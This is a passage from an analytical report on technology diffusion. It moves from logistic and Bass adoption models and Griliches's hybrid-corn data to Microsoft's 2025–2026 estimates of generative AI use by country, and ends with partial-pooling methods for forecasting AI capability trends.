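P ≈ K e^(r(t − t₀)) = e^(r(t − t₀) + ln K)

The ceiling K and the midpoint t₀ appear only in the combination ln K − r t₀, so a low ceiling with an early midpoint can give the same numbers as a high ceiling with a later one. Halving the ceiling has the same effect as delaying the midpoint by (ln 2)/r years.

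Two of Griliches's districts, one in north-eastern Wisconsin and the other in Illinois, illustrate this. Their slopes were 0.93 and 0.91, and they reached 10% of their ceilings within weeks of each other in 1937, but the ceiling was 60% in Wisconsin and 100% in Illinois. The table shows the share of corn land under hybrids on each fitted curve, and the share the Illinois curve would give if it were delayed by seven months.

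| Year | Wisconsin district | Illinois district | Illinois, seven months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1936 | 1.5% | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| 1937 | 3.6% | 6.3% | 3.8% |
| 1938 | 8.4% | 14.4% | 9.0% |
| 1940 | 31% | 51% | 38% |
| 1944 | 59% | 98% | 96% |

In 1938, it was not yet possible to tell whether the Wisconsin district was following the Illinois district's hybrid corn adoption curve seven months late or following a different curve. A delay would have been a reasonable conclusion. The two explanations differed by only 0.6 percentage points that year, too little to rely on because Griliches's figures came from postal surveys that about 70% of farmers did not answer. By 1944, the gap between the districts was nearly 40 points, and it would never close.

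Even a long record may not settle the matter, because ceilings can change. In 1957, Griliches estimated ceilings of 53% for Louisiana and 60% for Mississippi, but Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, wrote that the South was still rising towards 70% or 80%. He seems to have set the ceiling too high for the dry western plains. His estimate for north-western Kansas had been 95%, but in 1960 he put the western part of the state at 30% to 60% and said that it had already levelled off.

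Ceilings can rise because the technology keeps improving. Sutch reports that when researchers grew 41 hybrids from one company side by side in 1989 and 1990, yields rose by 1.16 bushels an acre for every year between the oldest variety, from 1934, and the newest. A later hybrid might therefore easily repay its cost on land where a 1930s hybrid could not. Griliches also mentions better markets for corn and large changes in the acreage planted as reasons.

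### The Bass model

The logistic curve describes the path of adoption but leaves open why people adopt. Bass offered the best-known answer in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). In his model, some people buy a new product on their own initiative and others because they see that people already have it. If F is the share of eventual buyers who have bought by time t, then

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

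The last factor, 1 − F, is the share who have yet to buy. Their chance of buying at any moment is p + qF, where p is the coefficient of innovation and q the coefficient of imitation. At launch F is zero, so initial sales depend on p alone. As F grows, imitation becomes the main driver of sales. Sales then fall because few potential buyers remain.

When q is larger than p, sales peak after

ln(q/p) / (p + q)

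years. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.4, for example, the peak comes after six years. If p is only 0.01, it comes after nine, although people imitate one another just as readily. Countries can therefore differ in timing because they have fewer enthusiasts or because the enthusiasts have less influence, and the two call for different forecasts. With p at zero, the formula reduces to the logistic curve, but then someone has to make the first purchase outside the model.

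Bass tested his model on eleven consumer durables, which are long-lasting household goods. It predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well, though on historical data. A company launching a product has a harder task, because it also has to estimate m, the total number of eventual buyers. With N buyers so far, sales per year are

pm + (q − p)N − (q/m)N²

The first two terms can't separate the market's size from the coefficient of innovation, because a large market with few enthusiasts looks the same as a small one with many. Only the last term can separate them. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.4, it amounts to about 2% of yearly sales when 5% of eventual buyers have bought. That is less than the ordinary variation in most products' sales, so the Bass model has the same ceiling problem as the logistic curve.

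Adoption can follow an S-curve even if people don't imitate one another. Everyone might ignore their neighbours and buy as soon as the price falls to what they can afford. If most incomes are near the middle and the price falls steadily, few people buy at first, then many, then few again. Imitation and falling prices can therefore produce the same curve, although advertising would speed up adoption in the first case and a price cut would do so in the second.

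A meta-analysis by van den Bulte and Stremersch (2003), *Contagion and heterogeneity in new product diffusion*, used the ratio q/p to look for evidence of contagion. A high ratio means a pronounced S-curve, with a slow start and a sudden rise. The ratio was higher for products with competing technical standards, where buyers have good reason to wait and see which standard others choose. National culture also affected the ratio, but only for products without competing standards.

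These results concern the shape of the curve as well as its speed. In the Bass model, sales peak when (1 − p/q)/2 of eventual buyers have bought. When q/p is 20, this is just under half, close to the midpoint of a logistic curve. When q/p is 2, it is a quarter, so most of the curve is a long slowdown. In that case, a forecaster who assumed a symmetrical curve would mistake the sales peak for the halfway point and predict a ceiling half as high as the true one.

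### Borrowing from other countries and other products

*Modeling Multinational Diffusion Patterns* observes that standard forecasting methods in international marketing tended to assume that a product would spread in much the same way everywhere. *Diffusion of New Products* reports that the Bass model has held repeatedly, for many products in many countries. Both can be right if the same equation works in most places but its parameters, p, q and m, vary between countries.

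Forecasters can borrow different parameters of the curve from different sources. A forecast for microwave ovens in Chile, for example, could draw on microwave ovens in other countries or on other appliances in Chile. Sudhir, Ainslie and Talukdar (2001) compared the two sources in *Investigating New Product Diffusion across Products and Countries*. They found that earlier products in the same country are the better guide to how many people will eventually buy, while the same product in other countries is the better guide to p and q, and so to how quickly sales will peak. The version published in 2002 adds that previous research had mostly covered industrialised countries, which makes countries look more alike than they are.

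Suppose earlier appliances levelled off at 30% of households in one country, and a new appliance has reached 70% of households in a richer neighbour. A forecast for the first country should base the new appliance's speed of adoption mainly on the neighbour but set the ceiling closer to 30%. This is partial pooling across both countries and appliances. Shifting the richer country's whole curve a few years later would overstate the market by a factor of more than two.

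Hybrid corn spread about three times as fast in some American states as in others, although the product and the country were the same. This may be because a seed that raises yields by 20% is worth much more to some farmers than to others, whereas a microwave oven heats food equally well everywhere. The speed of adoption in one place should better predict the speed in another when people in both places get similar benefits from the technology.

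### Do latecomers adopt faster?

Marketing researchers have often found that a product spreads more quickly in countries that get it later. The usual explanation is that people there can learn from experience abroad and avoid the early, unreliable versions. If this were a general rule, a country's delay at launch would overstate how far behind it will be later.

Hybrid corn did not spread along one curve everywhere. In Griliches's figures, the correlation between a state's start date and the slope of its adoption curve is −0.62, so states that started later also tended to adopt more slowly. Seed companies entered the South last because they expected to sell little there, and farmers were slow to switch because they had little to gain.

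Whether late-starting countries adopt a technology faster probably depends on why they started late. A country may catch up quickly if the manufacturer simply launched elsewhere first, because the product is proven and buyers are ready, but adoption is likely to be slow at every stage if the technology arrived late because few people there could profit from it.

Data on many technologies suggest that lagging countries often catch up. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, assembled records on about 115 technologies in over 150 countries across 200 years. For a typical technology, differences in adoption between countries shrank by 4% a year, a rate that halves a gap in about 17 years. They shrank three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

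Two countries on the same S-curve eventually converge even if one trails the other by a constant delay, so convergence alone does not show that latecomers adopt faster. To show that, a study has to compare the countries' speeds at the same stage of adoption rather than on the same date.

### Late arrival and light use

The share of farmland or households using a technology cannot exceed 100%. The amount of use has no such limit for many technologies, because people who have adopted them can go on to use them more. A household with electricity may run one lamp or heat the whole house. Economists call the number of users the extensive margin and the amount each user uses the intensive margin. The distinction applied even to hybrid corn, since almost no Iowa farmer planted all of his corn land with hybrids the first time he tried them.

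Comin and colleagues found that technologies don't spread along a logistic curve when the measure includes how much each adopter uses them (the intensive margin). They also found that countries differ about five times as much in their use of a typical technology as in income per person, and that countries rank in much the same order from one technology to another. The stable ranking agrees with Sudhir and colleagues' advice to estimate a country's level of use from its own history.

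The time a technology takes to arrive in a country is easier to compare. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, with wide variation between technologies and countries. The average was 47 years in an earlier draft, so it depends slightly on how it is estimated. Newer technologies arrived sooner after their invention than older ones.

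In comparisons of old and new technologies, the new ones will appear to spread faster than they do unless researchers correct for the date the data end. A dataset that ends in 2000 can't contain an adoption delay of more than ten years for a technology invented in 1990, and countries that had not adopted it by then may be missing.

Late arrival and light use call for separate parameters. Comin and Mestieri (2010), in *An Intensive Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, made a start on this with the same number of technologies and countries. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, they treated every country as following a common curve with two adjustments. In logarithms of use per person, this amounts to

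log y_i(t) = c_i + f(t − d_i)

f and d_i are again the common curve and the delay, and c_i shifts the curve up or down depending on how intensively the country uses the technology. A working version of the paper applies this equation to 25 major technologies in 139 countries and reports that it approximates their curves well.

The two adjustments moved in opposite directions over the two centuries. Poor countries now get new technologies sooner after rich ones than they used to, but they have fallen further behind in how intensively they use them. Anyone who tracked only arrival dates would conclude that countries were converging.

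*How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, a paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extends the sample to 31 technologies, including newer ones in computing and sustainable energy. It estimates the average delay at 41 years and reports that the delay has declined. On average, developing economies use a technology about 53% as intensively as advanced economies do.

That shortfall can easily pass for a delay. Suppose that use per person grows by 7% a year in both a rich and a poor country, and that the technology reached both on the same day, but the poor country uses 53% as much. The rich country was at the poor country's current level

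ln(1/0.53) / ln(1.07) ≈ 9.4

years ago. The poor country seems to be more than nine years late, although it adopted the technology on time. As with AI models' scores, only a bend in the curve can distinguish a delay from a permanently lower level.

The same problem affects single comparisons between countries. Spain had about as many personal computers per person in 2002 as the United States had in 1989, a lag of 13 years. But the lag doesn't show how much of the difference came from late arrival and how much from lower use, and only the part from late arrival would disappear with time alone.

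### The technologies that are missing

This history suggests that if a new technology succeeds, the share of people or firms using it will probably follow some kind of S-curve in each country. The speed and ceiling will often differ between countries.

Failed technologies rarely enter these datasets. Comin and Mestieri studied major technologies, which are major because many countries adopted them. Statistical agencies seldom keep counting a product for decades after people stop buying it, so researchers who need long records will mostly find successes. Hybrid corn was an extreme success. Griliches estimated from Kansas data that farmers earned a return of 300% to 1,000% on the extra cost of the seed, and he warned that his approach might work less well for technologies without such a large advantage.

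Broad categories also hide failures. Wallace founded his seed company in 1926, but until 1931 it sold no hybrid that lasted more than a few years. The weaker varieties caused no dip in the curve, because the official figures counted all hybrid seed and better varieties replaced the ones farmers gave up. A correct forecast for hybrid corn in general would have been badly wrong for any one of the early hybrids.

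The effect on forecasts can be large. Suppose ten new technologies all reach 5% of households at the same speed, then four go on to 80% and six stall at 10%. A researcher who later studies only the four successes will conclude that the normal ceiling is 80%. The average across all ten is 38%, but that would also be a poor forecast because none of them ends up near it. A better forecast at 5% would give a 40% chance of reaching 80% and a 60% chance of stalling at 10%. It would also help to look at evidence other than the curve, such as whether people who have tried the technology keep using it.

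## Is AI use spreading along one curve across countries?

Comparable figures on AI use by country cover little more than a year, so nobody can yet fit national curves for AI as Griliches did for hybrid corn. But a year is enough to test the strictest kind of shared curve, in which every country follows the same path with a different delay. The figures are Microsoft's estimates of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code on request. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts the world figure at 17.8% for the first quarter of 2026, up from 16.3% in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) led with 70.1%. The United States, where most of the leading models come from, was 21st with 31.3%.

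### From telemetry to a share of the population

Microsoft starts from telemetry, the usage data its software sends back. It pools and anonymises the data, then adjusts for each country's mix of devices and operating systems, its internet access and its population. As a simplified example, suppose 30% of the computers Microsoft can observe in a country connect to an AI service, and 60% of people there are online. If everyone online behaved like the people using those computers, 18% of the population would use AI. But many people go online only by phone, so the estimate depends most on the adjustment for devices where Windows computers are rarest.

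The estimates are weakest for some very large countries. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) says that Microsoft's coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China. ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*, a Finnish account of the second-quarter results, says that Microsoft also doesn't yet count some newer AI services. Microsoft's next edition will cover more of them, which should raise China's figure in particular.

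Microsoft defines a user as anyone who has used a generative AI product during the period, but Il Sole 24 Ore's *A livello globale, il 17,8% degli adulti in età lavorativa* (2026) says the estimates cover people who use AI for at least 90 minutes a month. Microsoft's quarterly report doesn't mention this threshold. If the threshold applies, the figures leave out many occasional users.

Another widely quoted figure is three times as high. Exame's *IA generativa chega a 53% da população mundial em três anos* (2026) reports a figure from Stanford's AI Index that generative AI reached about 53% of the world's population within three years. The article also lists 64% for the UAE, 61% for Singapore and 28.3% for the United States, which are Microsoft's figures for late 2025. The 53% can't be on the same scale as these country figures, because only the UAE and Singapore were above 50% in Microsoft's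 ranking, so no average of its countries could be that high. A survey that asked people whether they had ever tried AI could produce 53%, but whatever the figure's origin, it can't be used to check Microsoft's country estimates.

Figures for firms depend just as heavily on how adoption is defined. Exame, citing the AI Index, reports that 88% of surveyed organisations use AI, up from 78% in 2024, while the share using AI agents is still below 10% in most business functions.

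### A widening gap on a shared curve

Microsoft divides the world into a richer Global North and a poorer Global South, and the reported gap in AI use between them has widened with each edition of its report. The first two columns below show Microsoft's figures for the two halves of 2025. The last column comes from Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026), a news agency report on the second-quarter edition.

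| | June 2025 | December 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| North–South gap (points) | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |

Microsoft calls this a widening divide and says that adoption in the North grew more than twice as fast in early 2026 (2.8 points against 1.3). But the gap between two countries also widens before it narrows when one follows the same curve as the other after a fixed delay. The table shows two imaginary countries on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 80%, a speed of 1 per year, and midpoints in years 3 and 5.

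| Year | Leader | Follower | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 8 |
| 3 | 40% | 10% | 30 |
| 4 | 58% | 22% | 37 |
| 5 | 70% | 40% | 30 |
| 7 | 79% | 70% | 8 |

The gap in year 4 is more than four times as wide as in year 1, although the follower is two years late throughout.

Percentage growth is a better test. On a logistic curve with ceiling K and speed r, the share P grows at the rate

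(1/P) × dP/dt = r(1 − P/K)

The rate falls as P rises, so if two countries share a curve, the one behind must always be growing faster in percentage terms. In year 4 of the example, the follower's share is growing at a rate of 73% a year and the leader's at 27%.

AI use in the Global South grew more slowly than a curve shared with the Global North would predict. From June 2025 to June 2026, the share of people using AI grew by 26% in the North and 24% in the South. If both had followed one logistic curve with an 80% ceiling, at the North's speed, the South would have reached 17.2% by June 2026, but it reached 16.2%. A 100% ceiling gives a prediction of 17.0%, so the choice of ceiling hardly matters.

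The case for a real divide therefore rests on a shortfall of one percentage point rather than on the 12.6-point gap, and one point is a small difference for estimates of this quality. Both groups also mix countries at different stages of adoption, and such averages tend to rise more slowly than a single country's curve. In the latest quarter, AI use grew slightly faster in the South, by 5.2% against 4.7%.

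The coming revision for China could easily be larger than the shortfall. Microsoft's averages imply that the North has only about a fifth of the world's working-age people, so China must be in the South, where it makes up more than a fifth of the working-age population. If the new method raised China's figure by 10 points, the South's average would rise by about 2. Unless Microsoft revises the earlier editions too, most of the past year's widening of the gap between North and South will seem to disappear, even if no one new has started using AI.

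### Countries that started level

Comparing individual countries is a much sharper test. If all countries follow one rising curve with different delays, two countries at the same level at the same time must have the same delay and should stay level. In June 2025 several countries had almost identical levels of AI use. The 2025 figures below come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026). The June 2026 figures come from ETN and an Austrian report, Heute's *Österreich bei KI-Nutzung weltweit auf Platz 18*.

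| Country | June 2025 | December 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% | 13.9 |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% | 5.7 |
| Norway | 45.3% | 46.4% | 48.6% | 49.4% | 4.1 |
| France | 40.9% | 44.0% | 47.8% | 49.6% | 8.7 |
| Germany | 26.5% | 28.6% | 31.1% | 32.3% | 5.8 |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% | 6.7 |
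| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% | 14.7 |
| Italy | 25.8% | 27.8% | 30.2% | 31.4% | 5.6 |

Germany, the United States, South Korea and Italy were within a point of one another. A year later three of them were still within two points of one another, but South Korea was more than seven points ahead of the United States. The UAE and Singapore also started within a point of each other and ended nine points apart.

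Countries on a shared curve with fixed delays also can never overtake one another. France had passed Norway by June 2026, but the margin was too small to mean much. South Korea's passing of the United States is much harder to dismiss as noise. Microsoft says that between October 2024 and late 2025 use grew by about 80% in South Korea and by 25% in the United States, which implies starting levels of about 17% and 23%. South Korea was therefore about six percentage points behind the United States in October 2024, level in June 2025 and nearly eight points ahead in June 2026.

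This rules out a single curve that countries follow with different delays, unless Microsoft's measurements have drifted by several points in South Korea and not elsewhere. The countries' curves could still have a common shape. South Korea and the United States could both be on logistic curves with an 80% ceiling, if South Korea is climbing about twice as fast. They could also share South Korea's speed, if the American ceiling is only about 42%. Both explanations match the US figures for June 2025 and June 2026 equally well, so the early figures can't show which ceiling is right, as was also the case with hybrid corn. Their forecasts for June 2027 are less than three points apart (40% and 37%), but by June 2028 they differ by more than seven points.

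AI use in Singapore may be near a ceiling, since it rose less than a percentage point in the latest quarter. Even if it is, the same ceiling doesn't apply to other countries. Use in the UAE passed 64% at the end of 2025 and has risen another nine points since.

Thailand and Japan fit a shared curve more easily than their reputation for fast growth suggests. Microsoft reported that the share of people using AI rose by 36% in Thailand and 34% in Japan between June 2025 and March 2026, not far behind South Korea's 43%. But Thailand started from only about 9% and had reached 13.4% by June 2026, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026), a gain of little more than four points. A country that started at Thailand's level and grew at the US rate towards the same 80% ceiling would have reached 12.4%, so most of Thailand's growth is what one would expect at such an early stage.

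Japan exceeded the same benchmark by more. Growth at the American speed would have taken it from about 17% to 22%, but it reached 24.7% (凤凰网, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%*, 2026). South Korea exceeded its benchmark by eight points. Of the three Asian countries known for rapid growth, only South Korea clearly departed from the common curve.

### One fast quarter almost everywhere

The national figures also depart from a shared curve, on which a country's growth would depend only on its current level of AI use. In Microsoft's data, growth depends on the date too. AI use in Sweden was at 31.2% in June 2025 and rose 2.1 points over the next six months. In Austria it was at 31.4% in December 2025 and rose 2.7 points in the next three months.

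Austria's pattern was common. Of the top 25 countries in Microsoft's March 2026 ranking, all except New Zealand and Israel had gained more points in the previous three months than in the six months before that. Growth then slowed in every country with published June figures, in many cases to about half the pace.

A change in so many countries at once can't come from each reaching the steep part of its own curve. Better AI models could have caused it, and so could school and work calendars, since January to March has few long holidays. Part of the change could also come from measurement, because Microsoft switched from half-yearly to quarterly figures at the same time. If its figure for late 2025 is an average over the half-year, the next interval is four and a half months instead of three. Growth would still have sped up in the first quarter, but by much less.

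### Income and internet access

The large gaps in AI use between countries are easier to explain than the differences in how fast that use is growing. Exame reports that the AI Index finds a strong correlation between AI use and GDP per person, but income is far from a full explanation. AI use in the UAE and Singapore is higher than their incomes would predict, and it is lower in the United States than in Spain or New Zealand.

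Internet access must matter, since people who are offline can't use a chatbot. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) says that adoption is fastest where connectivity is strongest and that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to take part. Its later report puts internet access at 90.1% in the North and 65.7% in the South. Dividing AI users by internet users gives

27.5 / 90.1 ≈ 31% in the North
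15.4 / 65.7 ≈ 23% in the South

The North's rate of AI use is 1.8 times the South's among all people of working age, but only 1.3 times among those online, so internet access accounts for roughly half of the difference. The second ratio is approximate because the internet figures are for 2024 and cover all ages. The calculation is also partly circular, because Microsoft uses internet access as an input to its estimates, which lowers the estimate for a country with few internet users.

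Unequal internet access may also give the two regions different ceilings. If access stays at current levels and 80% of internet users in both regions eventually adopt AI, adoption will level off at 72% of people in the North and 53% in the South. The South's ceiling would rise if more people came online. Even with these separate ceilings, the South's speed over the past year works out about a fifth lower than the North's, so current access doesn't fully explain its slower growth. Weaker digital skills and unreliable electricity, which Microsoft also mentions, may explain the rest.

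### Language, policy and a viral moment

Microsoft attributes South Korea's surge in AI use to models' improved Korean, government policy and a craze for AI-generated pictures. On a benchmark based on the country's university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. Microsoft calls GPT-4o the turning point for Korean speakers and says it was released to all users in April 2025. That same month, pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli spread across Korean social media and brought in millions of first-time users.

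The order of events suggests that the first model and the pictures did more to raise AI use in South Korea than anything that came later. Use had already risen from about 17% to 26% by June 2025, two months before OpenAI released GPT-5. The policies that Microsoft lists date from July to November and include a national AI strategy committee, a law on AI and plans for specialist high schools, none of which is likely to have led many people to start using a chatbot within weeks.

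The language explanation fits the dates less well for Japan. Accuracy in Japanese on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from about 50% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to about 80% with GPT-4o by August 2024, which cut the gap with English from 20 points to 9. But AI use in Japan grew fastest in early 2026, a year and a half later. GPT-5, which had also been out for months by then, did slightly better in Japanese than in English on a harder version of the test. People may take a long time to notice that a tool has improved, or other causes may matter more, such as the new national policies and wider choice of AI products that Microsoft also mentions.

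Better language skills in AI models don't produce a surge in use everywhere. On the benchmark that Microsoft cites, models improved in 14 languages, including German and Italian, yet AI use rose by fewer points over the year in Germany and Italy than in the United States. Older models may already have been good enough in German and Italian for everyday use. Language would then hold back a country's AI use only until models became good enough, and millions of Korean speakers would have reached that point together. This explanation is reasonable, but Microsoft has not tested it against countries where models improved just as much in the local language and use did not surge.

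The UAE's lead has a different explanation. The country appointed a minister for AI in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and Microsoft cites a survey in which about 67% of people there trust AI, compared with 32% in the United States. The government still promotes AI heavily. According to The National's *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (2026), 35,000 government employees in Abu Dhabi have access to Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and state schools teach AI from kindergarten onwards.

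These programmes are too small to account directly for a rise of 13.9 points in a year, since the 35,000 employees are less than 1% of the UAE's working-age population. Government enthusiasm may encourage other people to use AI, but Singapore and Norway are also on Microsoft's list of countries that invested early in digital infrastructure, skills and government use, and AI use grew slowly in both over the same period. Early investment can help to explain why all three countries rank so high, but not why the UAE kept climbing when the others slowed down.

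### Restricted services and free alternatives

American AI companies don't offer their services everywhere, and DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, has taken much of the market where they don't. Microsoft estimates its market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. DeepSeek usage is two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions, which Microsoft attributes to the service being free and to promotion by Chinese companies such as Huawei. Few people use it in South Korea or Israel, where other services already meet local needs.

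DeepSeek's chatbot is free, and the company also publishes the model's weights. The free chatbot probably matters more to ordinary users, since they would need expensive hardware to run a large model themselves. Open weights help less directly, by letting local companies adapt a model to their own language or customers. Blu Radio's *Colombia se consolida como el país líder de Sudamérica* reports that Microsoft's second-quarter edition credits open weights with lowering costs.

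A high market share doesn't prove that DeepSeek brought new people to AI, because some of its users would otherwise have used another service. Growth rates are slightly better evidence. Between June 2025 and March 2026, the share of people using AI rose by 31% in Iran, 28% in Belarus and 25% in Russia, compared with 18% worldwide. This is consistent with a free service reaching people whom American companies don't serve. But Russia and Iran are among the countries where Microsoft has the least data, so the evidence is weakest in two of the countries that matter most here.

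None of these explanations comes from an experiment or from a comparison that holds the other causes fixed. The role of internet access is the most certain because it follows from how the technology works. The correlation with income is strong, but richer countries also have better connections, more office jobs and more people with digital skills, and national averages don't separate the effects of these factors. In its accounts of South Korea, Japan and the UAE, Microsoft starts with a country that did well and then looks for reasons. Microsoft also sells AI products and cloud services to governments, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that national investment works.

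### Have better models sped up adoption?

Faster progress in AI models has had no clear effect on the number of AI users. Epoch AI estimates that progress at the frontier sped up at some point in 2024 and has continued at a steady pace since September of that year. Microsoft's comparisons of AI use go back only to October 2024, so they don't cover the earlier period of slower progress.

Growth in use has been irregular since then. Microsoft says the world figure rose by 35% between October 2024 and late 2025, which implies a starting level of about 12%. From October 2024 to June 2025, the figure rose by close to 0.4 percentage points a month. The monthly gain was 0.2 points in the second half of 2025, 0.5 in the first quarter of 2026 and 0.3 in the second. The slowest period, the second half of 2025, began just before the release of GPT-5, when the frontier was advancing as fast as ever.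 The faster growth in early 2026 followed several strong releases in November and December, but one quarter is weak evidence of a link, particularly since Microsoft had just changed its reporting period.

The effect on how much some people use AI is far easier to see. AI coding agents were involved in 2.3 million merged pull requests (changes accepted into a software project) in March 2026 on GitHub, the code-hosting site that Microsoft owns, up from 83,000 in May 2025. That 28-fold rise in ten months is far larger than any change in the population figures. Uploads of code of all kinds rose by 78% in a year worldwide and by 129% in Japan. Microsoft links this growth to the coding models that Anthropic and OpenAI released from November 2025 onwards. Part of the growth must have come earlier, since the comparison starts in May, and upload counts don't measure whether the code was useful.

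Microsoft measures the share of the population that uses AI, not how much each person uses it. A programmer who asked a chatbot one question a month in 2025 and now runs coding agents all day counts as one user in both years. Yet better models seem so far to have had their clearest effect on the amount each person uses. Microsoft says that use has become more intense in the leading countries, but its evidence is that more than 30% of people now use AI in 26 economies, which is again a count of users.

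People also use AI differently across regions. According to Blu Radio's report on Microsoft's analysis of Copilot conversations, questions about schoolwork are 32% more common in the South than the world average, while advice and shopping research are more common in the North. Two countries with equal shares of users could therefore be at quite different stages if people in one use AI for an occasional search and people in the other use it for a large part of their work.

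## When does a shared curve forecast well, and when does it mislead?

A shared curve can forecast badly, as it would have for South Korea, where AI use rose well above the American level within a year of matching it. A developer's own curve can also mislead. Extending Meta's earlier trend would have given a score far below Muse Spark's, while the industry's shared curve, shifted by a fixed delay, came close to it.

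*Heterogeneity-adaptive shrinkage estimation and inference for linear panel models* (2026) describes the general trade-off between estimating each group separately and pooling the groups. Separate estimates are unbiased but imprecise, because each uses only a little data. A pooled estimate is more precise but biased for any group that differs from the rest. Many statisticians therefore use a weighted average of the two, with weights that depend on how noisy each group's data are and how much the groups really differ.

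### Four releases against fifteen

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, give the general formula for this kind of partial pooling. Let b be the slope fitted to one developer's own releases and s its standard error. Let μ be the average slope of all developers and τ the standard deviation of their true slopes around that average. The partially pooled slope is

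(b/s² + μ/τ²) / (1/s² + 1/τ²)

The formula weights each number by its precision, the inverse of its variance. If τ is zero, all developers share one slope and the formula returns μ. If τ is very large, the average carries no information and the formula returns b.

Two imaginary labs both have fitted slopes of 20 ECI points a year. Each releases a model every three months, and the scores vary around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points. One lab has four releases and the other has fifteen. The table uses a group average of 13 points a year, close to the best common slope for the eight companies compared earlier, and sets τ at 2. The fitted slopes of those eight companies have a standard deviation of 2.3, part of which is noise, so 2 is probably somewhat high.

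| | Four releases | Fifteen releases |
|---|---|---|
| Slope from the lab's own releases | 20 | 20 |
| Standard error of that slope | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| Weight on the lab's own slope | 24% | 95% |
| Partially pooled slope | 14.7 | 19.6 |
| Standard error after pooling | 1.7 | 0.5 |

For the lab with four releases, partial pooling lowers the year-ahead forecast by more than 5 points, or about four and a half months of frontier progress. It hardly changes the forecast for the lab with fifteen. But fifteen quarterly releases span three and a half years, and the formula assumes that the lab's slope stayed the same throughout. If the slope changed, as the frontier's did in 2024, the 95% weight is too high.

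Pooling can also make an estimate worse. Fairall and Glinnan (2026), in *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, explain that it reduces the average squared error only if the gain in precision outweighs the added bias. With a weight w on the lab's own slope, this is true when the lab's real slope differs from the group average by less than

s × √((1 + w) / (1 − w))

For the lab with four releases, the limit is 4.6 points a year, so pooling would help even if the lab really gained 17 points a year. For the lab with fifteen, the limit is 2.9. If that lab really gains 20 points a year, its own estimate would be better on average than the pooled one, though pooling changes the estimate by only 0.4.

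The least certain input is τ, because it has to be estimated from a handful of developers. Fairall and Glinnan advise researchers to report results for a range of pooling strengths instead of just one. For the lab with four releases, the estimate is 13.5 if τ is 1 and 16.9 if τ is 4, so anyone who quotes 14.7 should give that range too.

Partial pooling is most useful when people want to rank groups. Gelman and colleagues describe an experiment in which eight American high schools coached pupils for the SAT, a university entrance test. The estimated effects ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 28, with standard errors of 9 to 18. Partial pooling narrowed the range to gains of 5 to 11 points, and the top school's estimate fell from 28 to 11.

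They then simulated many such experiments with small but real differences between schools. With separate estimates, 7% of comparisons between two schools were statistically significant, and 37% of those had the wrong sign. With partial pooling, only 0.5% were significant, and 11% of those had the wrong sign. Ranking AI companies by fitted slope carries the same risk, since most have fewer than ten records each.

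The formula also assumes that developers vary around one average. If half of them gain 15 points a year and the other half have nearly stopped competing and gain 5, the average is 10, which matches neither group. Meta and Mistral may be such a case, since the method worked for Meta's Muse Spark but greatly overestimated the model Mistral released the same month.

*Time series clustering based on prediction accuracy of global forecasting models* (2023) develops one remedy, which is to sort the series into clusters and fit one pooled model to each. Gelman and colleagues suggest another, which is to pull each estimate towards a value predicted from the group's characteristics. For an AI company, that value could be the slope expected from the growth in its compute.

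### Sharing a rule without sharing a slope

A pooled forecast can give developers different slopes. For example, the rule "take the latest score and add last year's gain" applies to every developer, but it forecasts a gain of 10 points for a company that gained 10 last year and 16 for one that gained 16.

Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, prove a general version of this. One function can reproduce any set of forecasts that separate functions would make, as long as it can use the whole history of each series. They also explain why one function often forecasts better. Suppose a forecaster has 100 candidate curves and ten labs. Choosing one curve for all the labs means picking from 100 options, while choosing separately for each lab means picking from 100¹⁰ combinations, some of which will fit past noise very well. In the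 error bound they use, the allowance for this overfitting is about two and a half times as large for the separate choices, at 95% confidence.

Pooled methods also did well in tests on standard forecasting datasets, even when the series were largely unrelated. But their advantage grows with the number of series, and AI has perhaps a dozen serious developers, so a shared rule for AI would have to be very simple.

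### Six rules and 62 technologies

The best tests of shared rules come from other technologies. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected cost and production data for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy sources and beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They backtested six forecasting rules on these data.

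Two of the rules are well known:

Moore's law: cost = B × e^(−mt)
Wright's law: cost = B × x^(−w)

Here t is the date, x is the total number of units produced so far, and B, m and w are constants for each technology. Under this general form of Moore's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, while under Wright's law they fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

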